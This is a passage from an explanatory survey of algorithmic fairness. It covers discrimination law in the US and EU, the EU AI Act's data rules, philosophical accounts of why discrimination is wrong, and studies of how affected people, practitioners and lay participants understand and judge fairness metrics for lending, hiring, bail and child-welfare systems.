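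Some states and cities have also written rules for algorithms. Colorado's AI law of 2024, as first passed, defined "algorithmic discrimination" as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a protected attribute. This covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact, but because the definition includes only "unlawful" differences, which ones count depends on other laws. New York City has detailed rules for auditing hiring software for bias, though Barr and colleagues point out that the rules never define "bias".

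### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union directives and the UK's Equality Act 2010 make a similar distinction. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is justified.

Direct discrimination doesn't require a bad motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a British council let people of state pension age swim free. State pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, although the council only wanted to help pensioners. The case is also relevant to proxies, because the council's rule was based on pension age and didn't mention sex.

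Direct discrimination cannot be legally justified, even with accurate statistics, except in a few cases, mainly involving age. In the *Test-Achats* case (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on their different risks.

An indirectly discriminatory rule is legal if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, or by "proportionate" means in the wording of the British Act. The loan model does not use group membership, so the lender would probably face a claim of indirect discrimination. Avoiding bad loans is a legitimate aim. But the applicant's expert has found an equally profitable model with a smaller gap, so the lender would struggle to show its own model was necessary.

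European law has no general equivalent of the four-fifths guideline. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that this is deliberate. Judges decide case by case which people to compare, what evidence to accept and how large a disadvantage must be. A test for discrimination may therefore be impossible to automate.

Wachter and colleagues still think statistics can help judges, and propose a standard measure called conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the refusals with its share of the approvals, both overall and among people who are alike in some relevant way. In the loan table, Group B makes up 58% of refusals and 40% of approvals, which is a clear disadvantage. In the earlier example, 80 people in Group A and 40 in Group B had substantial savings. Among people with savings, Group B makes up a third of both refusals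 and approvals. Among people without savings, it makes up three-quarters of both. The disparity disappears once savings are taken into account, but a judge still has to decide whether savings are a fair reason to treat people differently.

*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023), whose subtitle includes the phrase "the law is not a decision tree", makes a related criticism. It argues that computer scientists' formulas and the Court of Justice's reasoning both rest on moral assumptions that often go unstated.

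The table matches the main formulas with the legal ideas they resemble.

| Formula or check | Similar legal idea | What the formula leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the protected attribute; the flip test | Disparate treatment; direct discrimination | Intent (in American law) and the use of proxies |
| Demographic parity, as a gap or a ratio | The opening step of a disparate-impact or indirect discrimination case | Justification and less harmful alternatives |
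| Conditional statistical parity | An impact case that allows for one legitimate reason | Whether that reason is good enough |
| Equalized odds | No established doctrine | |

Differences between legal and technical concepts are easy to miss when they share a name. *Fairness in KI-Systemen* (2023), a German survey, describes a fairness formula called "disparate impact", which is modelled on the American legal doctrine and divides one group's selection rate by another's. A result of 0.68 for a lender's decisions shows a gap between the two rates but does not account for the lender's reasons for it.

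"Disparate treatment" is even harder to turn into a formula. Researchers often take it to mean that a model uses the protected attribute. Xiang and Raji argue that an algorithm cannot have intentions, so the legal concept may not apply to the model. It does apply to people, such as a manager who adds applicants' districts to the model to keep out Group B. The manager intends to discriminate, even though the model never receives anyone's group.

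Discrimination law has a gap in intersectional cases. Black women have often lost because they could not show that an employer discriminated against Black people generally or against women generally. They would have the same problem challenging the model that approved all Black men and white women but rejected everyone else, because its selection rates were equal by race and by sex.

### Bias in the EU AI Act

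The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for the people who build models. The Act defines neither bias nor fairness, as Barr and colleagues point out. Article 10 instead sets requirements for the data that developers use in "high-risk" systems, which include most software that assesses people's creditworthiness. Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. These requirements mainly concern statistical bias.

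Article 10 also requires developers to look for certain biases and take steps to prevent and reduce them. These are biases likely to harm health and safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. A developer who finds an 18-point gap in selection rates therefore can't tell from the Act alone whether it is a prohibited kind of bias. The answer may depend on whether a court would accept the lender's justification. Barr and colleagues add that the documentation for a high-risk system must describe how it performs for the groups it is meant for, but developers have to look to technical standards for practical guidance.

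The rules for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the category that includes credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank that introduces its loan model in 2026 and never changes it significantly might never have to meet Article 10.

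The same regulation changes the rules on sensitive data. European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A lender that obeys these restrictions may be unable to calculate approval rates for ethnic groups. The original Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who needed the data to find and correct bias. A new Article 4a replaces that exception with one that also covers other developers and organisations that use AI systems, such as a bank that bought its model. The new article already applies, so developers can prepare for the 2027 deadline.

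Using the data must be "strictly necessary", a standard that EU data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to keep. All six of these conditions also apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect people's privacy.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
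- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The fourth condition seems to prevent a bank from giving the data to an independent auditor. Under the fifth, a bank that wants to recheck its model a year later may have to collect the data again. Outside the high-risk category, Article 4a permits these checks but does not require them.

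### What makes discrimination wrong

Barr and colleagues quote an ISO/IEC definition of fairness that excludes outcomes caused by "favoritism or unjust discrimination". The definition does not specify what makes discrimination unjust. Curto and Comim (2023), in *Fairness*, point out that some differential treatment is acceptable, such as a minimum age for a driving licence. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what makes other cases wrong, and three of them lead to different conclusions about the loan model.

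Suppose the labels in the loan table are accurate, the model uses savings and employment history but not group membership, and Group B repays less often because employers have kept its members out of steady jobs.

In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, that is, treats them as having less moral worth than others. Whether an act demeans people depends on what it means in their society, and it can do so without a bad intention or a bad result. Refusing someone a loan for lack of savings probably demeans nobody. But suppose the model also used applicants' home language, in a country where people have long treated Group B's language as a sign of dishonesty. A refusal on that ground could be demeaning, even if the language did help to predict repayment and the lender meant no insult. One difficulty is that people often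 disagree about what an act means, and the groups involved may disagree most.

Benjamin Eidelson, in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), focuses instead on how the decision maker regards people. He argues that discrimination is wrong in itself when it shows a failure to respect them, for example by giving their interests less weight than other people's or by ignoring the choices they have made as individuals. A lender shows disrespect if it knew about the expert's equally profitable alternative and ignored it because it didn't care about customers in Group B, but not if it searched for a less unequal model and found none. The dataset, model and decisions could be identical in both cases. On this account, a large inequality that arises without disrespect is not wrongful discrimination, although it may be unjust for other reasons.

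Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's *Born Free and Equal?* (2014) argues that discrimination, when it is wrong, is wrong because it leaves people worse off than they would have been without it, and that harm to people who are already badly off counts for more. This account gives the strongest case against the loan model, since each time the lender refuses someone in Group B who would have repaid, it adds to an existing disadvantage. The lender's motives and the social meaning of its decisions matter only through their effects.

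The size of the harm depends on what the original model is compared with. The expert's alternative would approve four more people in Group B, of whom two would repay and two would default, and those who default might be worse off for having borrowed. Compared with having no lender, the original model helps the 24 people in Group B who repaid. Judging the harm would require knowing what happened to people after the decision, which the loan table doesn't record.

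The harm account also has trouble explaining why discrimination is wrong when it does no harm. Suppose a loan officer turns away an applicant out of contempt for Group B, and the applicant then gets a cheaper loan from another bank. The applicant is better off, but most people would say the officer still wronged them, and Eidelson's account explains why.

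## What affected people and dataset makers mean by fairness

People who are refused loans have opinions about what the lender owes them, as judges and philosophers do. Since the late 2010s, researchers have asked members of the public what would make an automated decision fair, and have asked similar questions of people who build models and datasets. Researchers call all of these people stakeholders, meaning anyone who is affected by a model, uses it or helps to build it. Many of the answers concern things the loan table doesn't record, such as whether a lender should ask about telephones at all.

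### What interviews can show

Most of these studies rely on interviews, workshops or think-aloud sessions, in which people say what they are thinking as they work through a task. These methods are good for learning people's reasons, because an interviewer can ask whether someone who ticks "unfair" on a form dislikes the outcome, the data or the whole idea of letting a computer decide. They are poor for learning how common a view is, because the groups are small and consist of volunteers, who usually discuss invented cases in which they have nothing to lose.

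Since 2016, staff on the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a risk score when they decide which reports to investigate. For *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) showed eight social work students and four parents artificial records modelled on the county's. They asked whether a fair program should meet each of three definitions, for five attributes that included the child's age and the family's race. Of the 60 answers on each definition, 40 (67%) supported equalized odds, 26 (43%) supported demographic parity and 25 (42%) supported leaving the attribute out.

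The transcripts show that these percentages mix answers to different questions. Some participants thought the researchers were asking whether equal rates would be enough to make the program fair. Others thought the question was whether a fair program must have equal rates, or whether someone should force the rates to be equal. A person who saw equal rates as a good sign, but not a requirement, could therefore answer yes or no. Participants, including some who had endorsed equalized odds, also generally opposed making predictions worse for one group to equalise error rates. A survey with the same questions would have recorded the support for equalized odds but not this condition.

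### Thirty people and the German credit data

Luo and colleagues let members of the public choose which features to protect, which definition of fairness to apply and how large a gap to tolerate. Experts normally make these choices. The researchers recruited 30 people with no training in AI and analysed the choices of 26. Each participant spent nearly two hours with a researcher and a program that showed the German credit data and a model's predictions for 200 of the borrowers. The researchers never told participants how the model would rate them, because people tend to think a system is fairer when it favours them.

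Participants first picked the features on which they did not want the model to discriminate. Their most common choices were age, gender and foreign worker status, which experts who use these data also typically pick. But 15 of the 26 participants chose whether the borrower had a telephone, 12 chose the number of dependants and 10 chose the purpose of the loan. Each person chose six features on average, and together they chose all 20 available features except the size of the loan. Some complaints had nothing to do with protected attributes. One participant called the use of telephones "just nonsense", and another thought lenders should not prejudge what people want the money for.

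Participants then made 128 pairings of features with definitions, for which they could use eight ready-made definitions or describe their own. The last column of the table shows the number of people, counted from the individual results that Luo and colleagues published.

| Definition | Pairings | People who used it |
|---|---|---|
| "Counterfactual fairness" (in fact a flip test) | 31 | 13 |
| Custom definition | 28 | 10 |
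| Equal opportunity | 20 | 6 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 18 | 10 |
| Consistency with similar applicants | 18 | 8 |
| Equalized odds | 10 | 5 |
| Equal false positive rates | 2 | 2 |
| Predictive parity | 1 | 1 |
| Demographic parity | 0 | 0 |

Nobody chose to compare selection rates, as the applicant from Group B did in the loan example, and only one person chose to compare precision, as the auditor did. The developer's comparison of true positive rates was chosen more often, but two people made 14 of its 20 pairings. Two people also wrote 13 of the 28 custom definitions. The flip test had broader support, with half the participants using it on its own and seven more including it in a custom definition.

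The custom definitions mostly combined ready-made ones, for example by requiring both equal opportunity and a flip test. Two people asked for equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates. This seems to be the same as equalized odds, since the true negative rate is 1 minus the false positive rate.

Luo and colleagues report that 20 of the 26 participants used different definitions of fairness for different features. One participant wanted people with similar records to have similar results whatever their credit history, foreign workers who repay to have the same chance of approval as other repayers, and men and women to be compared only with people in similar circumstances. Another reasoned that a bank that considers an applicant's number of dependants should also look at salary or savings, which is the idea behind conditional statistical parity. The impossibility theorems concern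 several definitions applied to the same groups, so choices like these don't directly conflict with them.

Finally, participants set a tolerance for each pairing, from 0% to 100%. The average tolerances for the most common pairings were low, such as 6% for a flip test on age and 3.2% for equalized odds on foreign worker status. Both are well below the 10 points that experts often allow.

### How the study's design affected the answers

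The low tolerances are hard to interpret. A tolerance of 6% on a flip test means that changing the recorded age may alter the decisions for up to 12 of the 200 borrowers, while 6% on equal opportunity allows a six-point gap between groups. Luo and colleagues accept that such figures are not comparable. They also asked participants for the "maximum level of unfairness" they would accept, and few people will say 20% when a stricter answer has no downside for them.

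Some of the tolerances were also too small for the amount of data. The 200 borrowers included 55 women, so one decision changed the women's approval rate by almost 2 percentage points. Fewer than 5% of the borrowers in the full dataset are recorded as non-foreign workers, so the 200 probably included ten or fewer. In a group that small, one decision changes a rate by 10 percentage points or more, so whether the model met a 3.2% tolerance would depend largely on chance.

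The flip test's popularity shows support for ignoring irrelevant features. Participants saw a check that changed one entry and left the others alone, and several described exactly that when they explained their choice. One said that changing someone's age "shouldn't change things". The result is not evidence that people want lenders to imagine applicants' lives without past discrimination, although the test's label suggests that reading.

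This also casts doubt on the decision to leave out four of the 30 participants. Those four judged fairness by which features a model should use to work out whether someone can afford a loan. One wanted everyone to go through the "same litmus paper". Luo and colleagues excluded their answers, and some answers from three other people, because the study was about the fairness of outcomes rather than of training. But a model that doesn't use a feature always passes a flip test on that feature. The 20 participants who used the flip test, alone or in combination, were therefore asking for something very close to what the excluded four wanted, and the two groups make up 24 of the 30 participants.

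A follow-up by the same group, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, supports this reading. Luo and colleagues asked 18 people to describe fairness in their own words and then turn their ideas into rules that a program could check, which researchers call operationalization. This time the program also accepted rules about a model's inputs. Twelve participants wrote such rules, which made up 18 of the 47 rules.

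Ten of the input rules only excluded features. One participant banned gender, foreign worker status and telephone. Others were more elaborate, such as one that required the model to use credit history and savings, give gender and age no weight, and give credit history the most weight. The program's menu may have encouraged people to write rules of this kind, but half the participants had said that some features should not be used at all.

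Because of proxies, a model that follows these rules could still approve men and women at very different rates. That is a serious weakness if the goal is to protect women as a group. It matters less when someone objects that the telephone is irrelevant, because that person isn't comparing groups, and dropping the telephone from the model resolves the complaint.

The follow-up also makes it less striking that nobody chose demographic parity from the menu of nine definitions. Two of the 18 people combined demographic parity with a flip test. One of them wanted men and women to have equal chances of a good rating, and also wanted a change of gender to make no difference to any individual. When Cheng and colleagues asked about demographic parity alone, participants supported it in 43% of their answers. People who prefer another definition may still think equal selection rates are desirable. The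 menu also described each definition's strengths and limitations, which may have discouraged people from choosing demographic parity.

Chance and the choice of participants could also have affected the result. If one person in twenty preferred demographic parity, a random group of 26 would include none of them about a quarter of the time. The participants also weren't a random sample. Of the 30 people recruited, 27 were under about 40, 29 had a university degree, and fewer than half had ever applied for a loan. They came from ten countries, but the study shows little about how older or less educated borrowers would choose.

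### Complaints that the loan table cannot show

Psychologists who study decisions at work distinguish four kinds of justice. Distributive justice is about who gets what and whether they deserve it, and most fairness formulas in machine learning concern only this kind. Procedural justice is about how the decision was made, including which facts counted. Interactional justice means treating people with dignity and respect, and informational justice means giving them a candid and thorough explanation. Luo and colleagues combine these last two as "interactional fairness". People can lose out from a decision and still think it just, and a good explanation helps them judge whether the procedure was fair.

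In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues found that people apply all four ideas to computers. They showed 19 people in a small British city a series of invented cases in which a computer had refused someone a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, frozen their bank account or moved them off an overbooked flight. Most cases came with an explanation, such as a list of the factors that counted against the person or a description of a similar customer.

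The title comes from a participant's objection that the computer had put a man's chances at 20% without considering his actual ability. Others disliked judging anyone by the behaviour of people who merely resembled them. One complained that there was "no sense of negotiation", and another that there was no chance of human contact. Participants also complained about missing facts. One pointed out that a borrower who had failed to repay an earlier loan might have become terminally ill.

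Participants were more accepting of a decision when the person it affected could have acted differently. Some thought it fair to refuse a loan if the explanation told the applicant how much more they needed to earn, or how much less they needed to borrow, to be approved. They objected when the decision was based on gender or place of birth, which nobody chooses. The legal list of protected attributes doesn't fully reflect this concern with control. It includes neither speeding records nor low income, although a driver can slow down more easily than a poor applicant can earn more.

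The researchers considered asking participants to rate whether people could express their views during the process, but dropped such questions because test participants found them hard to apply to a computer. Participants still raised interactional complaints about the lack of human contact without being asked. A few, however, doubted that fairness applies to computers at all, and one called the result a "cold decision" that was understandable from the company's point of view.

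Binns and colleagues also ran two online experiments to find out which styles of explanation made decisions seem fairest. The style mattered mainly when the same people could compare several, and the researchers concluded that there may be no best one. People who want an explanation may therefore want different things from it.

*A Qualitative Exploration of Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Woodruff, Fox and colleagues, 2018) draws on workshops and interviews with 44 Americans from groups marginalised because of race or class. Most of them had not heard of algorithmic fairness. When they learned about it, they saw biased programs as part of a longer history of racial injustice and economic inequality that they already knew. Comparing one lender's error rates does not capture that history. Participants also said that unfairness could damage their trust in a company.

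Suppose two lenders had identical loan tables, and therefore identical rates on every measure. One explains every refusal, lets applicants correct their records and has a person reconsider the case on appeal, while the other just sends a form letter. Many of Binns and colleagues' participants would call only the first lender fair. On appeal, for example, an applicant could explain that an illness led to an old default. The law addresses some of these concerns. American lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, and European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of some automated decisions.

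Some people object to the system itself. Cheng and colleagues cite Virginia Eubanks, whose book *Automating Inequality* argues that child-welfare scores are fundamentally flawed because they draw on public records, which contain far more information about poor families. Equalizing error rates would not address this objection. Many child-welfare agencies think it would be wrong to ignore information that could protect a child. Families and welfare workers in an earlier study saw considerable benefits in some uses of these tools, but worried about bias and wanted a person involved in the decision.

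### Four parties to a hiring decision

Loan applicants and lenders want different things, and hiring involves even more parties. For *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) interviewed 40 people connected with Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency: ten recruiters, 16 other employees, nine job seekers and representatives of five companies. When a company advertises a job, the agency's software suggests suitable people from a database of more than 160,000 CVs, and recruiters decide whom to contact.

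When asked what fairness meant, most people first talked about job qualifications. They thought anyone who could do the job should have the same chance, whatever their age, gender or origin. Several job seekers also wanted employers to tell them why they had not got the job, or as one put it, to give them "a decent reject". Comparing selection rates would not show whether employers do this. A recruiter thought it unfair to waste people's time by suggesting jobs for which no employer would interview them. Others wanted accurate job advertisements so that people could judge whether to apply.

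Two sales managers talked about fairness to companies and thought a small firm should be able to reach the same qualified candidates as a famous one. One suspected that recruiters put more effort into jobs at big companies, which are likely to bring repeat business. Kaya and Bogers distinguish this from discrimination against job seekers, where the harm can be much more severe. But a definition of fairness that compares only groups of candidates would not cover unfairness to companies.

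When the interviewers then asked how people would check a list of 20 recommended candidates, participants who had talked about treating individuals alike compared groups instead. A recruiter said that if men and women each made up half of the qualified people, a list with 18 women would be a problem. Another participant reasoned that if five of 25 qualified people were women, one in five of those contacted should be women too. Kaya and Bogers match this idea to conditional demographic parity, which here means selecting qualified people from each group at the same rate. They warn that qualifications may reflect past exclusion.

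The order of the questions may explain part of this change. After people had given their own definition, the interviewers read them one about software that works differently for different groups, then described a list of candidates for a management job with only men at the top. This probably led some people to start thinking about groups. But the two kinds of answer also suit different tasks. A rejected applicant can ask whether the employer considered their qualifications, while someone checking a whole list has to look for patterns.

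Kaya works for the agency, and managers suggested which employees to interview, so staff may have been cautious. They still described customers who did not want candidates close to retirement or women with small children. Recruiters also admitted to practical sources of unfairness. One said that attention might start to wander around the twentieth CV, which disadvantages equally qualified people further down the list. None of the recruiters who discussed the list topped by men considered whether they would notice such a pattern in their own work.

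### People who build models and datasets

Builders face many of the same questions, but they also have to find data, meet deadlines and work within their organisation's limits. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), the best-known study of their needs, Kenneth Holstein, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267. Most interviewees said their teams saw data collection, rather than the model, as the most important place to improve fairness. Academic research had instead mostly taken the dataset as fixed and adjusted the model trained on it.

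The practitioners' focus on data fits many of the faults described earlier. If a lender's branches record defaults by different rules, adjusting its model may not help the lender learn who would have repaid. But practitioners who focus on data may overlook complaints about what happens after a decision. For example, a better dataset does not give a refused applicant an explanation or a way to appeal.

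The 2025 interviews in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* showed that the formal definitions still have a limited role in this work. Staff at the Danish agency could say what they would compare in a list of candidates, but the researchers matched those ideas to named metrics.

People who make datasets for others to use think of fairness more broadly than most of the formulas suggest. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), researchers interviewed dataset curators and sorted their accounts by theme. The curators' idea of fairness covers a dataset's composition (who and what the data include), the process of making it (how the makers treat the people who supply and label the data) and its release (who can use it, and on what terms).

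Measures such as the divergence between a dataset and a population capture only the dataset's composition. A face dataset could match the world's population perfectly even if its makers had copied every picture without permission and paid annotators almost nothing. That dataset would be unfair by the standard of process before anyone trained a model on it.

These aims can also conflict. The makers of FHIBE, the face dataset described earlier, treated the people in it well but ended up with only about 10,000 images. Copying pictures from the internet would have given them far more people from rare groups, and so better estimates of how well software works for those groups, but it would have meant treating the people in the pictures worse. Dataset makers face a similar choice when they decide whether to release a dataset publicly. Outsiders can check a public dataset for faults, but they can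 also use it for purposes that the people in it never agreed to.

### Disagreements within each group

People within the same group, whether builders or affected people, often disagree about what is fair. In the hiring study, only one participant fully supported equal quotas. A company representative thought quotas might be necessary in some fields to make managers notice their own bias, while two job seekers feared that strict quotas would exclude better-qualified people. Participants also disagreed about what counts as a qualification. An agency employee and a company representative included fitting in with the team, but other company representatives said they had made the mistake of hiring people who resembled their colleagues.

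Luo and colleagues' participants differed just as much. Five of the 26 did not select gender, and eight ranked an unprotected feature first. Their tolerances for custom definitions ranged from 0% to 40%. The flip test was the most popular choice, but six people did not include it in their answers, so a lender could not satisfy everyone in this group by adopting it.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether people agree about fairness by asking 12 participants to compare 14 pairs of child-welfare reports. All 12 agreed on only one pair, in which one report contained a much more serious allegation. When two reports differed only in the child's age, six people gave priority to the younger child and five treated both alike. The researchers saw no clear difference between social work students and parents, but with only four parents they could have detected only a very large one. They also did not select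 parents whom the hotline had investigated, who might have viewed the exercise differently.

The participants split evenly on race, with six wanting the program to ignore it and six wanting the program to take it into account. One parent feared that using race would leave room for "systemic racism". A student wanted the program to ignore gender but give priority to people of colour, because they were more likely to need help. In this system, however, priority makes the county more likely to investigate a family, and an investigation can end with the removal of a child. The student saw a high-risk label as an offer of help, but critics who worry about the large number of Black children in foster care see it as a threat. These people would have to agree on whether the label is a benefit or a harm before they could agree on which rates should be equal.

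## Tests of whether people understand and accept the formal definitions

Researchers have run experiments on whether people can work out what a formal definition of fairness requires and on whether they endorse it. These questions are separate because someone who rejects demographic parity may understand it and think it wrong, or may wrongly believe that it requires a lender to approve equal numbers of people from each group rather than equal shares of each group's applicants. Few experiments have asked the same people both questions.

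### How well people understand the definitions

An early study that did ask both is *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, by Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020). They left algorithms out and described each definition as a rule that a hiring manager must follow. Under demographic parity, for example, women's share of the job offers had to equal their share of the applicants. Nine questions then tested whether people could apply the rule. One asked whether the rule always lets the manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. (It doesn't, because women's share of the most qualified applicants may differ from their share of all applicants.)

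In a first survey, 147 people answered nine questions about demographic parity and got 6.2 right on average. Seven of the questions had only two possible answers, so someone who guessed would get about four right. Of the 146 people who described their approach, 57 said they had relied at least partly on their own ideas about the right decision instead of the rule, and those 57 averaged fewer than five correct answers.

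In the second survey, the researchers randomly gave each of 349 people one of four rules. The rules were demographic parity, equalized odds and two versions of what the researchers call "equal opportunity". One version compares the shares of unqualified men and women who receive offers (false positive rates), and the other compares the shares of qualified men and women who don't (false negative rates). The average score was 53%. People with at least a bachelor's degree scored 14 percentage points higher than people who hadn't finished high school. The false negative version was the hardest, with scores 11 points lower than for demographic parity.

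The difficulty may lie in the wording rather than the idea. The false negative rate is 1 minus the true positive rate, so turning down 20% of qualified people in each group is the same as making offers to 80% of them. Saha and colleagues tested only the negative version, which may have been much harder to understand than the positive one. Several participants wrote that they didn't understand why an employer would turn down qualified people at all.

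People who understood a rule less well tended to object to it less, though the link was weak. The correlation between liking a rule and scoring well was −0.11, on a scale from −1 to 1. Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a rule can also see what must be given up to follow it. They worry that people with the least education, whom biased software may hurt most, will be the least able to object to it. Majority support for a definition in a poll may include people who have misunderstood it.

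The comparison between rules is less reliable than the finding about education. In the second survey, answers to some of the nine questions were only weakly related to answers to the others, so the researchers dropped the worst questions for each rule. This left four to eight questions per rule, with four for the hardest rule. The 11-point gap is therefore a difference between scores on partly different tests.

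### Finding a disadvantaged group without understanding the metrics

In newer studies, people explore a model's results instead of reading a rule. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested FairAware, a tool they had designed with human resources (HR) specialists. It displays the results of software that suggests vacancies to job seekers. The data describe 10,000 invented candidates, and the researchers built in biases by age, gender and language skills.

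The FairAware tool shows four measures under everyday names: gaps in selection rates ("group balance"), ratios of selection rates ("impact ratio"), consistency, and a flip test ("what-if fairness"). It combines them into an overall score, and users can change how much each one counts.

The participants were 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers, who spent about 70 minutes on the study. They took the same test of understanding before and after using the tool. The median score rose from 39.6% to 43.2%, less than half a point on a 12.5-point test. No comparison group took the test twice without using the tool, so practice may explain some of the gain. The HR employees did no better than the job seekers.

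Even so, 42 of the 70 correctly named the group that was most disadvantaged on an attribute of their choice. Only four named a wrong group, and most of the other unsuccessful answers were vague, such as "gender" instead of "female". Scores on the test of understanding didn't predict who would succeed. Verheyden and colleagues report that time spent on the task was the only significant predictor, although the successful participants were also younger. FairAware's home page lists the three groups with the worst overall scores, so a user can find a disadvantaged group by looking for a low number, without knowing what the number measures.

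People were also poor judges of their own understanding. How well they felt they understood the tool correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.26). It correlated more strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness metrics (0.51), but that familiarity had little connection with test scores (0.20). Verheyden and colleagues conclude that a confident user who has looked through the tool once does not provide the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires.

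The paper itself shows how easy it is to confuse these measures. It explains that an impact ratio below 0.8 usually counts as a sign of discrimination. Its later example of a misunderstanding is someone who thinks a high impact ratio means the algorithm is fair, which is broadly right by the paper's own definition.

The low scores do not show that people understand less than half of what the formal definitions mean, because the questionnaire was new and nobody has validated it. Questions involving the tool's overall score carried 72% of the points, while questions that asked directly about the definitions carried only 16%. Someone could understand demographic parity well and still score badly because they couldn't follow how the tool combined its four measures. The data were also invented, and the participants' answers had no consequences. Still, people also had difficulty with the metrics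 in the 2026 credit study by Luo and colleagues, where nine participants said that understanding them took considerable time and effort, even with a researcher present to answer questions.

### Equal selection rates or equal error rates

Experiments on endorsement usually show people results and ask which are fairer. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) showed each participant ten imaginary defendants, along with each defendant's race and sex, whether they later reoffended, and what two algorithms had predicted. The participant chose the algorithm that seemed more discriminatory, then did the same for another pair, up to 20 times. The two algorithms in each pair were equally accurate overall.

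After each answer, a program updated its estimate of which of four definitions the participant was following: demographic parity, equal accuracy, equal false negative rates or equal precision. It then chose the next pair to narrow down the possibilities. Of the 100 people who judged crime predictions, the program matched 80% to demographic parity with high confidence. Of another 100 who judged skin cancer predictions, it matched 73%. No other definition fitted more than 4% of either group. The researchers had expected most people to care about error rates in criminal cases and accuracy in medical ones.

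A smaller trial weakens this result. The researchers displayed the calculated disparities for each algorithm, so participants didn't have to count. Demographic parity still fitted the responses of 17 of 20 participants in the crime version, but only 9 of 20 in the cancer version. The paper describes both as majorities, although 9 of 20 is less than half.

Srivastava and colleagues argue that the most appropriate definition for an algorithm is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that this assumes people are good judges of what is fair. Even if 80% of people favoured equal selection rates, a lender or court would still need a reason to think the majority is right.

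A year later, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) found less support for equal selection rates in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness*. They asked 502 people to compare two imperfect models for deciding which defendants should get bail. Each model treated Black and white defendants equally in one respect and unequally in another. The possibilities were accuracy, false positive rates (a false positive is a defendant mistakenly denied bail), the share of defendants granted bail, and whether the model used race.

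When people were asked to choose between equal false positive rates and equal accuracy, 54% to 57% preferred equal false positive rates and 15% to 18% preferred equal accuracy, depending on which race the inequality hurt. The rest were unsure. People also compared equal false positive rates with equal chances of bail, which is demographic parity. If the inequality hurt white defendants, 47% preferred equal false positive rates and 16% preferred equal chances of bail. If it hurt Black defendants, people had no significant preference.

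Participants did not broadly agree on any definition. In the nine versions of the experiment without a significant preference, at least 24% of people favoured each side. In eight of the 12 versions, most participants preferred a human judge to either model. They often explained that a judge can consider each case individually.

Harrison and colleagues also asked separately whether each model was biased and whether it was fair. Of the participants, 39% rated at least one model as at most "somewhat" biased and at most "somewhat" fair. One of them thought a model was unbiased because it mistakenly denied bail to 35% of defendants of each race, but added that this "still seems like a high error rate".

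### Merit, race and the reasons for a gap

People's judgments can also depend on what they know about the applicants. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) told 200 participants about a loan officer with $50,000 to lend and two applicants who each wanted all of it. The participants knew only how likely each applicant was to repay. They rated the fairness of giving everything to the applicant more likely to repay, splitting the money equally, or dividing it in proportion to the repayment rates. If the rates were 70% and 40%, the proportional split gave the applicants about $31,800 and $18,200.

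People rated the proportional split as fairer than the equal one in all four versions of the experiment. They also rated it as fairer than giving everything to the better applicant, but this difference wasn't significant when the rates were very far apart (90% and 10%, or 100% and 20%). The researchers call the proportional rule "calibrated fairness", though it differs from the calibration of scores described earlier. They see the result as evidence that people prefer this rule to both the rule of treating similar people similarly and the rule of never favouring a worse applicant over a better one.

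This evidence is indirect, because participants rated ways of dividing money without seeing the definitions. A proportional split satisfies the rule against favouring a worse applicant too, and people may simply have liked it as a compromise between the two extremes. Such a split is also hard to use when a lender must approve or refuse each application in full.

In a second experiment, 1,800 new participants also learned the applicants' race. When the repayment rates were very far apart, participants rated giving all the money to the applicant with the higher rate as fairer than an equal split only if that applicant was Black. Saxena and colleagues interpret this as some support for affirmative action. Harrison and colleagues found no significant effect of which race a model disadvantaged, but they had only about 40 people in each version of their experiment, compared with about 225 in Saxena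 and colleagues', so they could easily have missed an effect.

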